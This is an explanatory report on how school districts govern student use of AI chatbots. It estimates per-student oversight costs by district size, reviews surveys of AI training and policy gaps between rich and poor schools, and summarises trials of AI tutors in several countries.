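Chicago's public schools block AI tools that the district has not approved, so students on the school network can use only products that somebody has checked. Blocking also spares the district from supervising dozens of chatbots that send alerts in different ways or not at all.

But a block covers only the school's own devices and network. A student with a phone and a data plan can open ChatGPT at lunch, and the district's filter, monitoring software and teacher dashboards won't cover the conversation. OpenAI can also use it to train its models unless the student or a parent opts out. Districts can't easily measure how many students do this because they have no record of the conversations. A student with neither a phone nor a home computer has only the approved tools, so a strict block may leave wealthier students with unsupervised chatbots and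 poorer ones with supervised chatbots or none.

Blocking is also becoming harder as companies build AI into other products. Google has said it can't take AI out of its search products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), although Los Angeles switched off the AI summaries on students' devices in November. On December 1, parents from eight states sued to make Google remove Gemini from its education products. Google replied that schools can manage access and set digital curfews.

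Schools also need staff who know how to supervise approved chatbots. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Mote (2026), who runs the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, cited a national survey in which 57 percent of schools and districts provided no training on using AI safely or monitoring it. A teacher without that training may not know that the school's chatbot keeps transcripts, or what to do when an alert arrives.

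## Why small and poor districts have less support

The yearly cost of using a chatbot safely has four parts: the license, the oversight work that a district does once for everybody, teacher training, and the handling of alerts. Per student, it comes to:

cost per student = license + (fixed oversight cost ÷ students) + (training hours × hourly pay ÷ students per teacher) + alert handling

### A yearly budget

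The table below uses assumed figures. The license costs $24, alerts cost $2 per student, and vetting, contracts, rules and account management together cost a fixed $90,000 a year. Each teacher has 15 students and gets six hours of training at $45 an hour.

| Cost per student | 800 students | 5,000 students | 40,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | $24.00 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| Fixed oversight cost | $112.50 | $18.00 | $2.25 |
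| Training | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Alerts | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $156.50 | $62.00 | $46.25 |
| Total with a free license | $132.50 | $38.00 | $22.25 |

The smallest district pays more than three times as much per student as the largest, entirely because of the fixed cost. A free license cuts the largest district's bill by about half but the smallest's by only 15 percent, so the smallest then pays six times as much per student.

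Khanmigo now costs small districts $10 per student, which would put the total at $142.50 per student in a district of 800. The average American public school teacher earns a little over $70,000 for roughly 1,500 contract hours, so the assumed $45 an hour is slightly low even before benefits. The $2 assumed for alerts is also low, since handling them would cost about $3.30 per student at the rate estimated earlier for Lawrence, Kansas. Keeping somebody on call at night would add about $27 per student in the smallest district and 55 cents in the largest.

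The fixed cost is the least certain figure. It grows with district size, because a large district has more schools to consult and more software to connect. A small district may also spend far less than $90,000 because it skips some of the work. The next table still assumes a free license but varies the fixed cost.

| Fixed cost in the small district | Fixed cost in the large district | Total per student, 800 students | Total per student, 40,000 students |
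|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $90,000 | $132.50 | $22.25 |
| $90,000 | $450,000 | $132.50 | $31.25 |
| $30,000 | $450,000 | $57.50 | $31.25 |
| $30,000 | $1,500,000 | $57.50 | $57.50 |

The large district has 50 times as many students, so it loses its per-student cost advantage only if its fixed cost is also 50 times the small district's. That is unlikely, because a lawyer reads a vendor's privacy terms once no matter how many students will use the product. A small district that spends only $30,000 has probably skipped a security review or a proper test of the chatbot, so it spends less but is also less protected.

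The formula does not account for student poverty, so any district with 800 students and a free license faces the same $106,000 bill, roughly the cost of one teacher with benefits. A district with expensive property can raise that money locally, but a poor one would probably have to cut something else.

Poverty raises the cost itself only slightly. High-poverty schools tend to lose more teachers each year and have to train their replacements. If new teachers need six hours of training and returning teachers need two, a district that replaces a quarter of its teachers every year pays for an average of 3 hours per teacher, and one that replaces a tenth pays for 2.4 hours. The extra training costs less than $2 per student.

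### What principals report

If the budget is roughly right, schools in small districts are likely to have built less support around AI, whichever chatbots they use. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, collected data that can test this. They invited the principals of 73,239 public and private schools to take a 15-minute survey between December 2025 and February 2026, and 1,254 replied. They weighted the answers to match the country's schools.

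Teachers adopted AI much faster than schools prepared for it. Principals reported that teachers were using generative AI in 6 percent of schools by June 2022 and 90 percent by June 2025. By then, only 64 percent of schools had given staff any training on it, and about three-quarters had no contract for an AI tutor.

Campos and Singleton explain this lag with a simple model. A school's payoff from AI is Λ + B − C, where Λ is the value of easy uses such as lesson planning, B is the extra benefit from integration (the policies, training and routines built around AI), and C is the cost of integration. Teachers will use AI whenever Λ is positive, but the school will start on training or a policy only if the first step adds more to B than to C. District size affects C because a policy written once can serve many schools. The model also assumes that better AI makes integration more valuable. If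 so, differences between schools would matter more as chatbots improve.

The integration index is the equally weighted average of seven parts, each put on a common scale. Its unit is the standard deviation (σ), which is based on how widely schools' scores are spread.

| Part of the index | What earns a high score | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | a policy covering at least three of five topics, such as privacy and plagiarism | oversight |
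| Staff training | training by June 2025, with extra credit for quality or coverage | oversight |
| AI tutoring | a current license or contract | purchasing |
| Student use | the school encourages it, with clear rules | attitude, and partly oversight |
| Teacher adoption | teachers started using AI early | use |
| Principal's own use | the principal uses AI for up to four kinds of administrative work | use |
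| Future plans | the principal expects AI in most teaching within three years | enthusiasm |

Schools with more disadvantaged students scored lower, by 0.07 to 0.11σ for each standard deviation increase in disadvantage, whether disadvantage was measured by subsidized lunches, test scores or neighborhood income. A public school where 80 percent of students qualified for subsidized lunches scored about 0.18σ below one where 30 percent did. The gap did not shrink when Campos and Singleton controlled for state and the neighborhood's racial makeup.

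Principals' beliefs were the best predictor of AI integration. Schools whose principals thought AI had improved learning scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher. Schools where enthusiastic teachers had promoted AI scored about 0.2 higher, and the 13 percent that had spent pandemic aid on AI scored about 0.25 higher. Having at least $5,000 available for AI also predicted higher integration.

General spending per pupil and administrative spending were weak predictors of a school's score. The obstacles principals named, such as cost, student misuse and gaps in teachers' skills, were also weak predictors. Principals who complain about cost may have already tried to buy something, so their complaints may be a poor sign of how much progress a school has made.

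The factors that raise scores did not explain why poorer schools score lower. Enthusiastic principals and flexible budgets are about as common in poor schools as in richer ones, or more so, and adjusting for them did not change the gap in scores. Only adjusting for district size made a noticeable difference, cutting the gap from about 0.11σ to 0.07σ, or 36 percent. Then adjusting for spending per pupil as well changed almost nothing.

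This fits the budget, in which a small district's problem is that it has too few students to share the bill. Vendors may also contribute by giving small customers less help, as Khan Academy does.

### Charter and private schools

Charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, scored 0.23 to 0.33 standard deviations below traditional public schools, and private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 below traditional public schools. If scores follow a bell curve, a charter school 0.33 standard deviations below the average would rank around the 37th percentile, and a private school 0.39 below it would rank around the 35th.

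Both kinds of school are free to move faster than a district, but Campos and Singleton suggest that this freedom may not make up for the lack of a central office and of attention from vendors. One reason is that a school with 300 students and no district or network behind it would have to cover the $90,000 fixed cost in the budget alone, at $300 per student.

The private school result also suggests that money doesn't explain the whole divide, since private schools tend to serve better-off families. Some of these schools may have decided they want less AI, as the researchers acknowledge. The estimates are based on 87 charter schools and 143 private ones, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. Adjusting for beliefs, budgets and barriers made both gaps slightly larger, though the changes were too small to mean much statistically.

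### How far to trust the principals' survey

The disadvantage gap is small. A school 0.1 standard deviations below the average would rank at about the 46th percentile, and a gap of that size means disadvantage accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in schools' scores. Many poor schools have done more than rich ones, so poverty alone is a bad way to identify the schools that need help.

The 36 percent figure for district size is uncertain because, in the same analysis, Campos and Singleton's estimate of the link between size and integration is imprecise. The true share could be much smaller or larger. BFI's *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), a summary from the research institute that published the paper, states the link more confidently, describing integration in larger districts as "meaningfully higher."

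The data also describe different schools at one point in time, so they can't show that a small district would do better if it merged with a neighbor. Large districts differ from small ones in location, in the salaries they offer specialists and in how many vendors approach them, and any of these differences could cause the pattern.

All the answers come from principals describing their own schools, and some were recalling what teachers had done more than three years earlier. A principal who is keen on AI may notice more of it. Self-reporting is a particular problem for the finding about beliefs, because the index counts the principal's own use and expectations. A principal who uses AI every day will probably score higher on those parts and also be more inclined to believe that AI helps students.

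Only two of the seven parts clearly measure oversight. A school where teachers took up ChatGPT in 2022 and the principal uses it for everything could score well without a policy or any training. A school that trained every teacher, wrote careful rules and discouraged students from using chatbots could score no higher. However, the gaps were similar when Campos and Singleton calculated a separate index from the policy, training and tutoring questions, and when they dropped each of the seven parts in turn. The paper describes the training score inconsistently. According to one passage, training earns extra credit if the principal found it effective, but according to others, it earns extra credit if it reached at least a quarter of the staff for two hours or more.

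Fewer than 2 percent of the invited principals replied. To test for bias, the researchers offered randomly chosen principals between $5 and $20 to take part. The payments raised the response rate from 1.3 percent to as much as 1.9 percent, and the gaps were about the same with or without them. So slightly reluctant principals resemble willing ones, but the test can't show whether the 98 percent who didn't answer even when offered money do too.

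### Which districts train their teachers

RAND avoids some of these problems in its surveys by asking school districts the narrower question of whether they have trained teachers on AI. The share of districts that had done so rose from 23 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2024, K-12 Dive reported. In fall 2024, the gap between low-poverty and high-poverty districts was 28 points, far larger than any gap in the principals' survey.

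Schools showed a similar pattern earlier that year. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, a RAND study by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, surveyed 3,631 principals in spring 2024, and only 18 percent said their school or district had provided any guidance on AI. The study defined the lowest-poverty schools as those where fewer than a quarter of students qualify for subsidized lunches, and the highest-poverty schools as those where at least three-quarters do.

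| RAND measure | Lowest poverty | Highest poverty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals reporting any AI guidance, spring 2024 | 25% | 13% | 12 points |
| Districts that had trained teachers, fall 2024 | 67% | 39% | 28 points |
| Districts expected to have trained teachers, fall 2025 | 87% | 62% | 25 points |

The last row comes from a May 2026 presentation by the Center on Reinventing Public Education, a research group that works with RAND. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) gives the two percentages as the current position of high-income and low-income districts. But it cites RAND's report from spring 2025, and the numbers match RAND's projection for fall 2025. Education Week (2025) described that projection as nearly all low-poverty districts and six in ten high-poverty ones, if districts stuck to their plans. The two percentages therefore most likely show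 what districts planned to do.

Districts have fallen short of their training plans before. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports that in fall 2023, 60 percent of districts expected to have trained teachers on AI by the end of that school year. A year later only 48 percent had, so districts made about two-thirds of the increase they had planned. If they again made two-thirds of their planned increase in 2025, about 81 percent of low-poverty districts and 55 percent of high-poverty ones would have trained teachers by that fall, which would still leave a gap of about 26 points.

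Even on the optimistic projection, poor districts would make up a growing share of those without training. In fall 2024, 61 percent of high-poverty districts had offered none, compared with 33 percent of low-poverty districts. By fall 2025, those figures would fall to 38 and 13 percent, so high-poverty districts would go from nearly twice as likely to about three times as likely to have offered no training. Melissa Kay Diliberti, one of the RAND researchers, told Education Week that high-poverty districts may not be able to give their schools the time and money to try out AI tools and learn to teach well with them.

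Diliberti and colleagues found that urban districts, many of them large, were the least likely to train their teachers, so district size does not fully explain the gap in support. One reason may be that a larger district can spread the cost of a privacy review over more students, but its training costs rise with the number of teachers. In the budget, six hours of training for every teacher would cost about $14,000 in a district with 800 students and $720,000 in one with 40,000. A poor city district may therefore be able to afford the privacy review but not the training.

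### How much training teachers get

A district counts as having trained its teachers even if it held one workshop for a few of them. Teachers' own answers are less encouraging. Education Week (2025) surveyed 693 educators and found that half of teachers had attended at least one session on AI by fall 2025, up from 42 percent a year earlier and 13 percent in 2023. Dusseault and colleagues found that 55 percent of teachers had AI training from their school or district, but only 2 percent reported substantial training.

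The six hours of training in the budget are therefore well above what most teachers have had. One hour per teacher would cost $3 per student instead of $18. With a free license, that would cut a large district's total from $22.25 to $7.25 per student, and the district would still appear on paper to have trained its teachers. In CoSN's 2026 survey of technology leaders, 70 percent of districts had an initiative to train teaching staff on AI tools, up from 51 percent the year before. Yet 52 percent of the leaders were still very concerned about a lack of training for using AI in lessons.

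Money alone would not solve this. Education Week (2026) asked 651 teachers in February and March 2026 how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, and 13 percent said not at all and 24 percent only slightly. Some of them may have good reasons. A district can pay for six hours of training and require teachers to attend, but reluctant teachers may not change anything afterward.

### Guidelines and written policies

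CoSN found that 79 percent of districts had guidelines on AI in early 2026, up from 57 percent in 2025. In Campos and Singleton's survey, 58 percent of principals said there was no written policy on generative AI. Both findings can be right because different people answered different questions.

"Guidelines" is the looser term, because districts could count a paragraph added to an existing document, and many did. In CoSN's survey, 56 percent had added generative AI to their acceptable use policy, the rules students and staff accept for school computers, and 46 percent had updated their rules on academic integrity. Only 38 percent had written a new policy on AI, which is close to the remaining 42 percent of principals in the other survey, who reported a policy or possibly a draft of one. In CoSN's survey, 34 percent of districts had covered data privacy, and 19 percent had changed their rules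 for choosing teaching materials.

The surveys also differ in their dates and in what they counted. Campos and Singleton asked about the situation in June 2025, while CoSN surveyed districts in early 2026, after a year in which many had written rules. CoSN counted each district once and heard mainly from districts with a technology leader. Campos and Singleton counted schools, including private and charter schools that no district policy covers. Some principals may also not know about a line their central office added to the acceptable use policy, in which case that line probably isn't guiding many teachers either.

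Teachers' reports suggest that much of the guidance never reaches them in writing. In a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation poll described in Semafor's *Teachers aren't getting formal guidance on AI, poll finds* (2026), only 18 percent of teachers had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI across classroom tasks. Nearly half had received informal guidance, such as a conversation.

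Informal advice costs almost nothing, which may be why it is so common, but it leaves teachers guessing. Ray Yanek, an English teacher in Streator, Illinois, told Education Week (2026) that some colleagues don't try AI because, without guidance, they don't know what is acceptable. Administrators often feel unready to advise them because AI was not part of their own training, and they say they have little time to learn about it. In a small district, the person who should write the rules may also be the principal and testing coordinator and handle calls from parents. PACE, a California education policy center, also found in interviews with that state's districts that individuals' use of AI often outpaced any coordinated policy or support.

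### Which students use chatbots most

Many students started using AI for schoolwork before their teachers trained them to use it. RAND's surveys found that 54 percent of students used AI for schoolwork in the 2024–25 school year, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Dusseault and colleagues presented more recent RAND figures, in which 62 percent of students reported using it for homework, up from 48 percent ten months earlier. Only 19 percent said their teachers had trained them to use it for schoolwork.

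Black and Hispanic teenagers use chatbots more than white teenagers do. In a fall 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 31 percent of Black teenagers and 31 percent of Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22 percent of white teenagers. A year later, Pew found that about 70 percent of Black and Hispanic teenagers used any chatbot, compared with 58 percent of white teenagers.

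The pattern by income differs from the pattern by race. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62 percent of teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52 percent in households earning less. Character.AI, a companion app that did badly in the safety tests described earlier, was used by 14 percent of the lower-income group and 7 percent of the higher-income group. Poorer teenagers are thus less likely to use the tool that teachers are learning about and more likely to use one that few schools would approve.

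Black and Hispanic students are much more likely than white students to attend high-poverty schools, which are the least likely to have teachers trained in AI or clear guidance on its use, so heavy chatbot use and weak support probably coincide in many schools. This is an inference, because Pew surveyed teenagers at home and RAND surveyed districts and principals, and neither matched students' chatbot use to their teachers' training. Heavier use is also not necessarily worse use, since a student whose school has few counselors and no tutoring may turn to a chatbot for help that others get from an adult.

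The gap between rich and poor schools is smaller in teachers' use of AI than in their training. RAND's fall 2023 survey found no significant difference in AI use between teachers in high-income and low-income schools, though few teachers in the sample used AI at all, according to Education Week. A larger RAND survey of 9,126 teachers of English, math and science the following spring found more use in the lowest-poverty schools. Teachers almost everywhere have since started using AI, so schools can no longer avoid its risks by withholding it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, found that 85 percent of teachers used AI in 2024–25, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026).

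### Colleges and universities

Colleges show the same split between use and support. *Into the Digital AI Divide*, the 2025 AI Landscape Study from the higher education technology association EDUCAUSE, found that people at small and large institutions used AI personally to about the same extent and were similarly optimistic about it, but their institutions differed in the resources and staff they could put behind it. The share of institutions with an acceptable use policy covering AI rose from 23 percent in the 2024 study to 39 percent in 2025, so colleges were roughly as far along as the school districts CoSN surveyed that year.

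The fixed cost in the budget would come to 17 cents per person at California State University (CSU), which has 533,000 students and employees. Even if CSU spent ten times as much on oversight, it would pay under $2 per person. The country's roughly 100 historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) enroll about 290,000 students, an average of 2,900 each. An HBCU of that size would pay about $31 per student if it worked alone.

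A wealthy liberal arts college may be even smaller. With 2,000 students, it would pay $45 per student for oversight, but it might charge more than $60,000 a year in tuition and have a large endowment. Many HBCUs have neither high tuition nor a large endowment. In 2023 the federal government told 16 governors that their states had underfunded Black land-grant universities by more than $12 billion over three decades, compared with the older land-grant universities in the same states. Oversight costs about the same at two colleges of the same size, but a wealthy college can pay for it from a single donor's gift, while a poorer one may have to leave a teaching post empty.

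Community colleges are often large enough to spread the fixed cost, but they are more likely to struggle with training. About two-thirds of their instructors work part-time. Six hours of training at $45 an hour costs $270 per instructor, whatever the teaching load. That is about $2 per seat for a full-time instructor with five classes of 25 students, and more than $5 for a part-timer with two classes of that size. If a college doesn't pay instructors to attend, many part-timers will miss the training, as they may be driving to a second campus when the session starts. Those who do attend may have to repeat it at their other college, which will have its own chatbot and rules.

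## Whether chatbots widen or narrow gaps in learning

High-poverty schools have built somewhat less support around AI than richer ones, but that doesn't settle whether chatbots will leave their students further behind. A gap in test scores changes only when one group gains more than the other. A group's average gain is roughly the share of its students who use the chatbot times the effect on those who do:

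new gap = old gap + (share using × effect in the richer group) − (share using × effect in the poorer group)

A chatbot's effect on learning depends on the support around it as well as on the chatbot itself, so the same product can have different effects in two schools. Suppose students at a wealthy school start 0.80 standard deviations (SD) ahead of students at a poor one. At the wealthy school, 70 percent of students use the chatbot, which raises their scores by 0.10 SD. The table shows the result for two kinds of support at the poor school.

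| Support at the poor school | Gain at the poor school | Gain at the wealthy school | Gap afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sessions with a trained teacher | 70% × 0.20 = 0.14 | 70% × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Free accounts only | 30% × 0.05 = 0.015 | 70% × 0.10 = 0.07 | 0.855 |

With scheduled sessions, the poor school's students gain more than the wealthy school's, perhaps because fewer of them can get help from a parent or private tutor, so the gap narrows. With free accounts only, the poor school's students still learn slightly more than they would without a chatbot, but the gap widens. If unsupervised use lowers scores, heavy use does more harm. For example, if 70 percent of the poor school's students used the chatbot and lost 0.10 SD each, the gap would reach 0.94 SD.

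Most trials report the average effect on all students who got access, including those who never opened the tool. A district can expect the same average effect only if its own students use the tool as much as the students in the trial did.

### A plain chatbot and one with guardrails

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that a chatbot can lower scores. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey took part in fall 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's math. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

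Only the practice period differed between classes. Some students had their notes and textbook. Others had laptops with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or with GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints but not the answer. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem and a list of common student mistakes. Each chatbot figure in the table is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

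| Average score out of 100 | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the chatbot available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without it | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its students did about as well on the exam as those with textbooks. Its guardrails therefore prevented most of the harm but didn't improve learning. Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

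The first version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* examines why GPT Base harmed learning. Students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent the same message, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Wrong answers might have misled students, but its logical errors during practice made little difference to how much worse they did on the exam. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a crutch.

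Today's chatbots rarely get high school math wrong, so the most relevant results are those for problems that GPT Base always solved. On those problems, GPT Base raised practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did. Its estimated effect on the exam was still negative, but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Both chatbots also narrowed the spread of scores during practice, but the spread on the exam was about the same as without them. A teacher who judged by homework alone would wrongly conclude that weaker students were catching up.

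This matters most for a school that can supply only a plain chatbot. GPT Tutor's guardrails took teachers' time, which is another fixed cost. At 15 minutes each, a teacher would need about 14 hours to write up the 57 practice problems. A full year of math in the same three grades would take about 190 hours, or $8,550 at $45 an hour. A district with 800 students has about 185 in those grades and would pay $46 per student, while a district with 40,000 would pay less than a dollar per student.

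Vendors now build some guidance into their chatbots. Khanmigo gives hints, and ChatGPT and Gemini have free study modes that lead students through a problem. But a student who wants the answer can leave the study mode off, and a school with no one supervising won't know.

### Later studies of plain chatbots

Researchers have since found cases in which plain chatbots did no harm. In a review of this research, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describe an experiment with 199 American college students. Those whose chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. In another experiment, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used general AI tools knew more about it than those who used traditional resources, both right away and a week later.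 Among 241 German students in grades 7 to 9, a standard chatbot was as effective as one with added prompts about study strategies.

Many of these participants were adults with a single topic to learn and no homework to finish. Evidence from ordinary schoolwork looks more like the Turkish result. Researchers analyzed 3.2 million interactions that American students from fifth grade through college had with ALEKS, a math practice program. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the easily pasted problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems.

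The ALEKS study covers students who chose for themselves when to use a chatbot, though it wasn't a randomized experiment. A plain chatbot probably does the most harm to students who have an assignment due and no supervision. Schools that can't offer supervised sessions leave more students in that position.

### After-school sessions in Nigeria

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, evaluated a World Bank after-school program in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15 attended two 90-minute English sessions a week for six weeks, working in pairs with the free version of Microsoft's Copilot. Each session began with a prompt the team had written to make Copilot act as a tutor. Teachers, after three days of training, walked around the room to keep students on task. Monitors recorded attendance, power cuts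 and other problems.

The researchers chose participants by lottery from 1,328 volunteers. Winning a place raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations (SD) on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and by 0.24 SD on its English questions alone. The most persuasive result is a gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which the researchers did not design and which covered the whole year's work.

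The researchers equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure is so large partly because, by their conversion, an ordinary school year in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 SD. They also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD from a full year of sessions, assuming every extra session would help as much as the first twelve. That projection is probably far too high, since students in an Indian after-school program that used older adaptive software gained 0.37 SD in math and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months.

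The trial has other weaknesses. Students who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of Copilot from that of 18 more hours of supervised English. The researchers argue that extra teaching in groups of this size usually does little. Thirty-six percent of lottery winners and half of the losers missed the final test, though the estimated gain remained positive after corrections for this. Leaving out the largest school cut the overall effect to 0.16 SD. The World Bank has reproduced the results from the original data, which confirms the calculations but can't show that the program would work elsewhere.

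Gains were larger for students from better-off households and for those with higher earlier marks. For some of the poorest students, the sessions were among their first experiences with a computer. Stronger students also attended more often, and each session attended was associated with a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations. The program may have narrowed the gap between these public schools and richer ones while widening gaps among their own students.

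The six weeks cost about $48 per student. Writing the lessons and prompts accounted for about $15 of that, and a school that reused them wouldn't have to pay it again. Adding one more student cost about $9. A full year would cost $124 per student, which is more than governments in low-income countries typically spend on all of a child's schooling.

### A math tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana

Rori, a math tutor that runs on WhatsApp, is cheaper. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it at 11 schools in Ghana run by Rising Academies, the company that built Rori. At five of the schools, students in grades 3 to 8 borrowed phones for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. Rori gave them short lessons, with a hint after a mistake and then a worked solution. Teachers stayed in the room mainly to fix technical problems.

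Over about seven months in 2023, students with Rori improved by 5.1 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.1 points at the other six schools, a difference of 0.36 SD. Each additional student costs about $5 a year, so a gain of 0.1 SD costs about $1.40. In the Nigerian program, the same gain in English costs $3.80 by the lowest estimate, which counts only the cost of adding one more student.

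The result is less certain than it looks. Researchers randomly assigned whole schools but analyzed the data as if they had assigned each student separately. With only 11 schools, one excellent principal could account for part of the difference. A quarter of the students missed the final test, and they had started with lower scores than those who took it, so the published average leaves out many of the students who most needed help.

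A larger trial of Rori provides better evidence that a chatbot can narrow gaps. *Exploring AI's Disruptive Promise for Education Systems in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, 2025) reports that the trial's 1,035 students gained 0.26 SD after six months, with especially strong gains among students who were behind their grade level.

### Chatbots that help the adult

A chatbot can also advise a tutor instead of talking to the student. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied 783 online tutors who taught math by text chat in a school district in the American South. Their 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 at nine schools, had scored below grade level, and came mostly from low-income families. When a student made a mistake, tutors in one randomly chosen group could click a button to get suggested replies, such as a question that would expose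 the misunderstanding.

Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a lesson. For students of the lowest-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. The tool costs about $20 per tutor a year, while coaching a teacher costs at least $4,800. Poor schools tend to have less experienced teachers, so a tool that helps weaker staff most could narrow the gap between schools.

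However, the researchers roughly estimate a full-year gain of 0.024 SD on a standardized math test, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Tutors clicked the button only about once per session. The $20 is also in addition to the wages of full-time tutors, whom many poor districts can't afford. FEV Tutor, the company that employed the tutors in the study, closed in January 2025.

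A more general tool had the opposite effect on weaker teachers. In a spring 2025 trial at a chain of private schools in Turkey, 193 teachers either received a chatbot for planning lessons, writing tests and other work or carried on as usual. Walker and colleagues reported that the chatbot didn't change average exam scores, but scores fell among students of lower-performing teachers, and students in general became less motivated and less confident. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish studies, told FutureEd's *From the Field* that teachers seemed to be using the chatbot's materials in place of their own, with very little interaction.

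The free teacher accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are more like this general tool than like Tutor CoPilot. A district that hands them out without training could therefore help its strongest teachers while hurting the students of its weakest teachers. The Turkish schools were private, so the effect might differ in poor public schools.

Early results from Bogotá, Colombia, are more hopeful. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing trial, in 158 public schools in low-income areas, of a lesson planner that helps math teachers adapt lessons to students at different levels. After about three months, students whose teachers had the planner scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This estimate comes from only 29 schools, which the researchers did not choose at random, and some schools in the wider trial did not stay in their randomly assigned groups.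 The final tests were due by the end of 2026.

### Who gained most in the newest trials

Google's education team ran one of the largest trials of 2026, with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their math lessons. Students worked in pairs on goals their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations.

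The largest American trial, with 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, was less encouraging. All the students practiced math on the same computer program. Adding an AI tutor slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions, and they did no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped only when students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, and then only on one of the items they had practiced.

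In Taiwan, 770 high school students took a five-month programming course with the same AI tutor. The software chose each exercise for some students based on how they had been working, and gave the rest a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Students whose exercises were chosen for them individually scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without help.

| Trial | Average gain | Who gained most |
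|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, after-school English | 0.24 SD | better-off students and those with higher earlier marks |
| Sierra Leone, math lessons | 0.26 SD | students with higher earlier scores |
| Ghana, larger Rori trial | 0.26 SD | students behind grade level |
| Taiwan, programming course | 0.15 SD | beginners and lower-tier schools |
| United States, Tutor CoPilot | 4 points in lesson tests passed | students of lower-rated tutors |

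Stronger students gained most in trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where they held open conversations with a general chatbot, while weaker students gained most in trials in Ghana and Taiwan, where software set the order of the work. In an open conversation, a student has to know what to ask and notice when an answer makes no sense. In a study of 179 mostly engineering undergraduates, those who were better at prompting a chatbot and checking its answers learned more from it. Two trials of each kind, in different countries and subjects, are too few to prove that structured software narrows gaps. Still, a poor school choosing between free tools has some reason to prefer one that decides what the student should practice next.

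Some evidence also comes from American schools that used Coursemojo, the literacy tool that Sumner County, Tennessee, adopted after its pilot. Sixth-graders who used it at 12 schools scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state English test than similar students who did not. In a second study at 13 schools, users scored 10.5 points higher on Texas's state test but no higher on the MAP reading test. Neither study was randomized, so schools that were already improving may have been more likely to choose the product.

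### How many students use what they are given

Even a good AI tutor doesn't benefit a school if students never open it. In *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us*, Bronson (2026) describes ten AI projects in American classrooms that her organization, Accelerate, funded. In a North Carolina district, 98.5 percent of eligible students registered for a literacy tool, but only 28 percent used it. In a large urban district in Georgia, 52 percent used the same tool. At 11 middle schools in Florida, 56 percent of eligible students had opened a math tool at least once.

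If the literacy tool raised its users' scores by 0.20 SD in both places, the North Carolina district would gain 0.06 SD on average and the Georgia district 0.10 SD. Use can vary even more between individual schools. In one charter school network, students' average use of a math tutor ranged from 0.7 to 5.6 days a week.

Schools with high use had built the tool into the school day, had an adult on site to support teachers, and had planned for interruptions such as testing weeks and staff shortages. Bronson doesn't break the figures down by income. But a school that can't fill its teaching posts will find all three harder, so low use probably coincides with poverty in many places.

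Khanmigo is the best-known school chatbot, but there seems to be no public figure for the share of students with access who use it. Khan Academy officials have acknowledged that many don't use it at home. Evidence from other Khan Academy products may suggest what would help. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) describe a field experiment with Khan Academy, on which they worked with the social welfare department of Uttar Pradesh, India. They credit the gains to supervised use at school.

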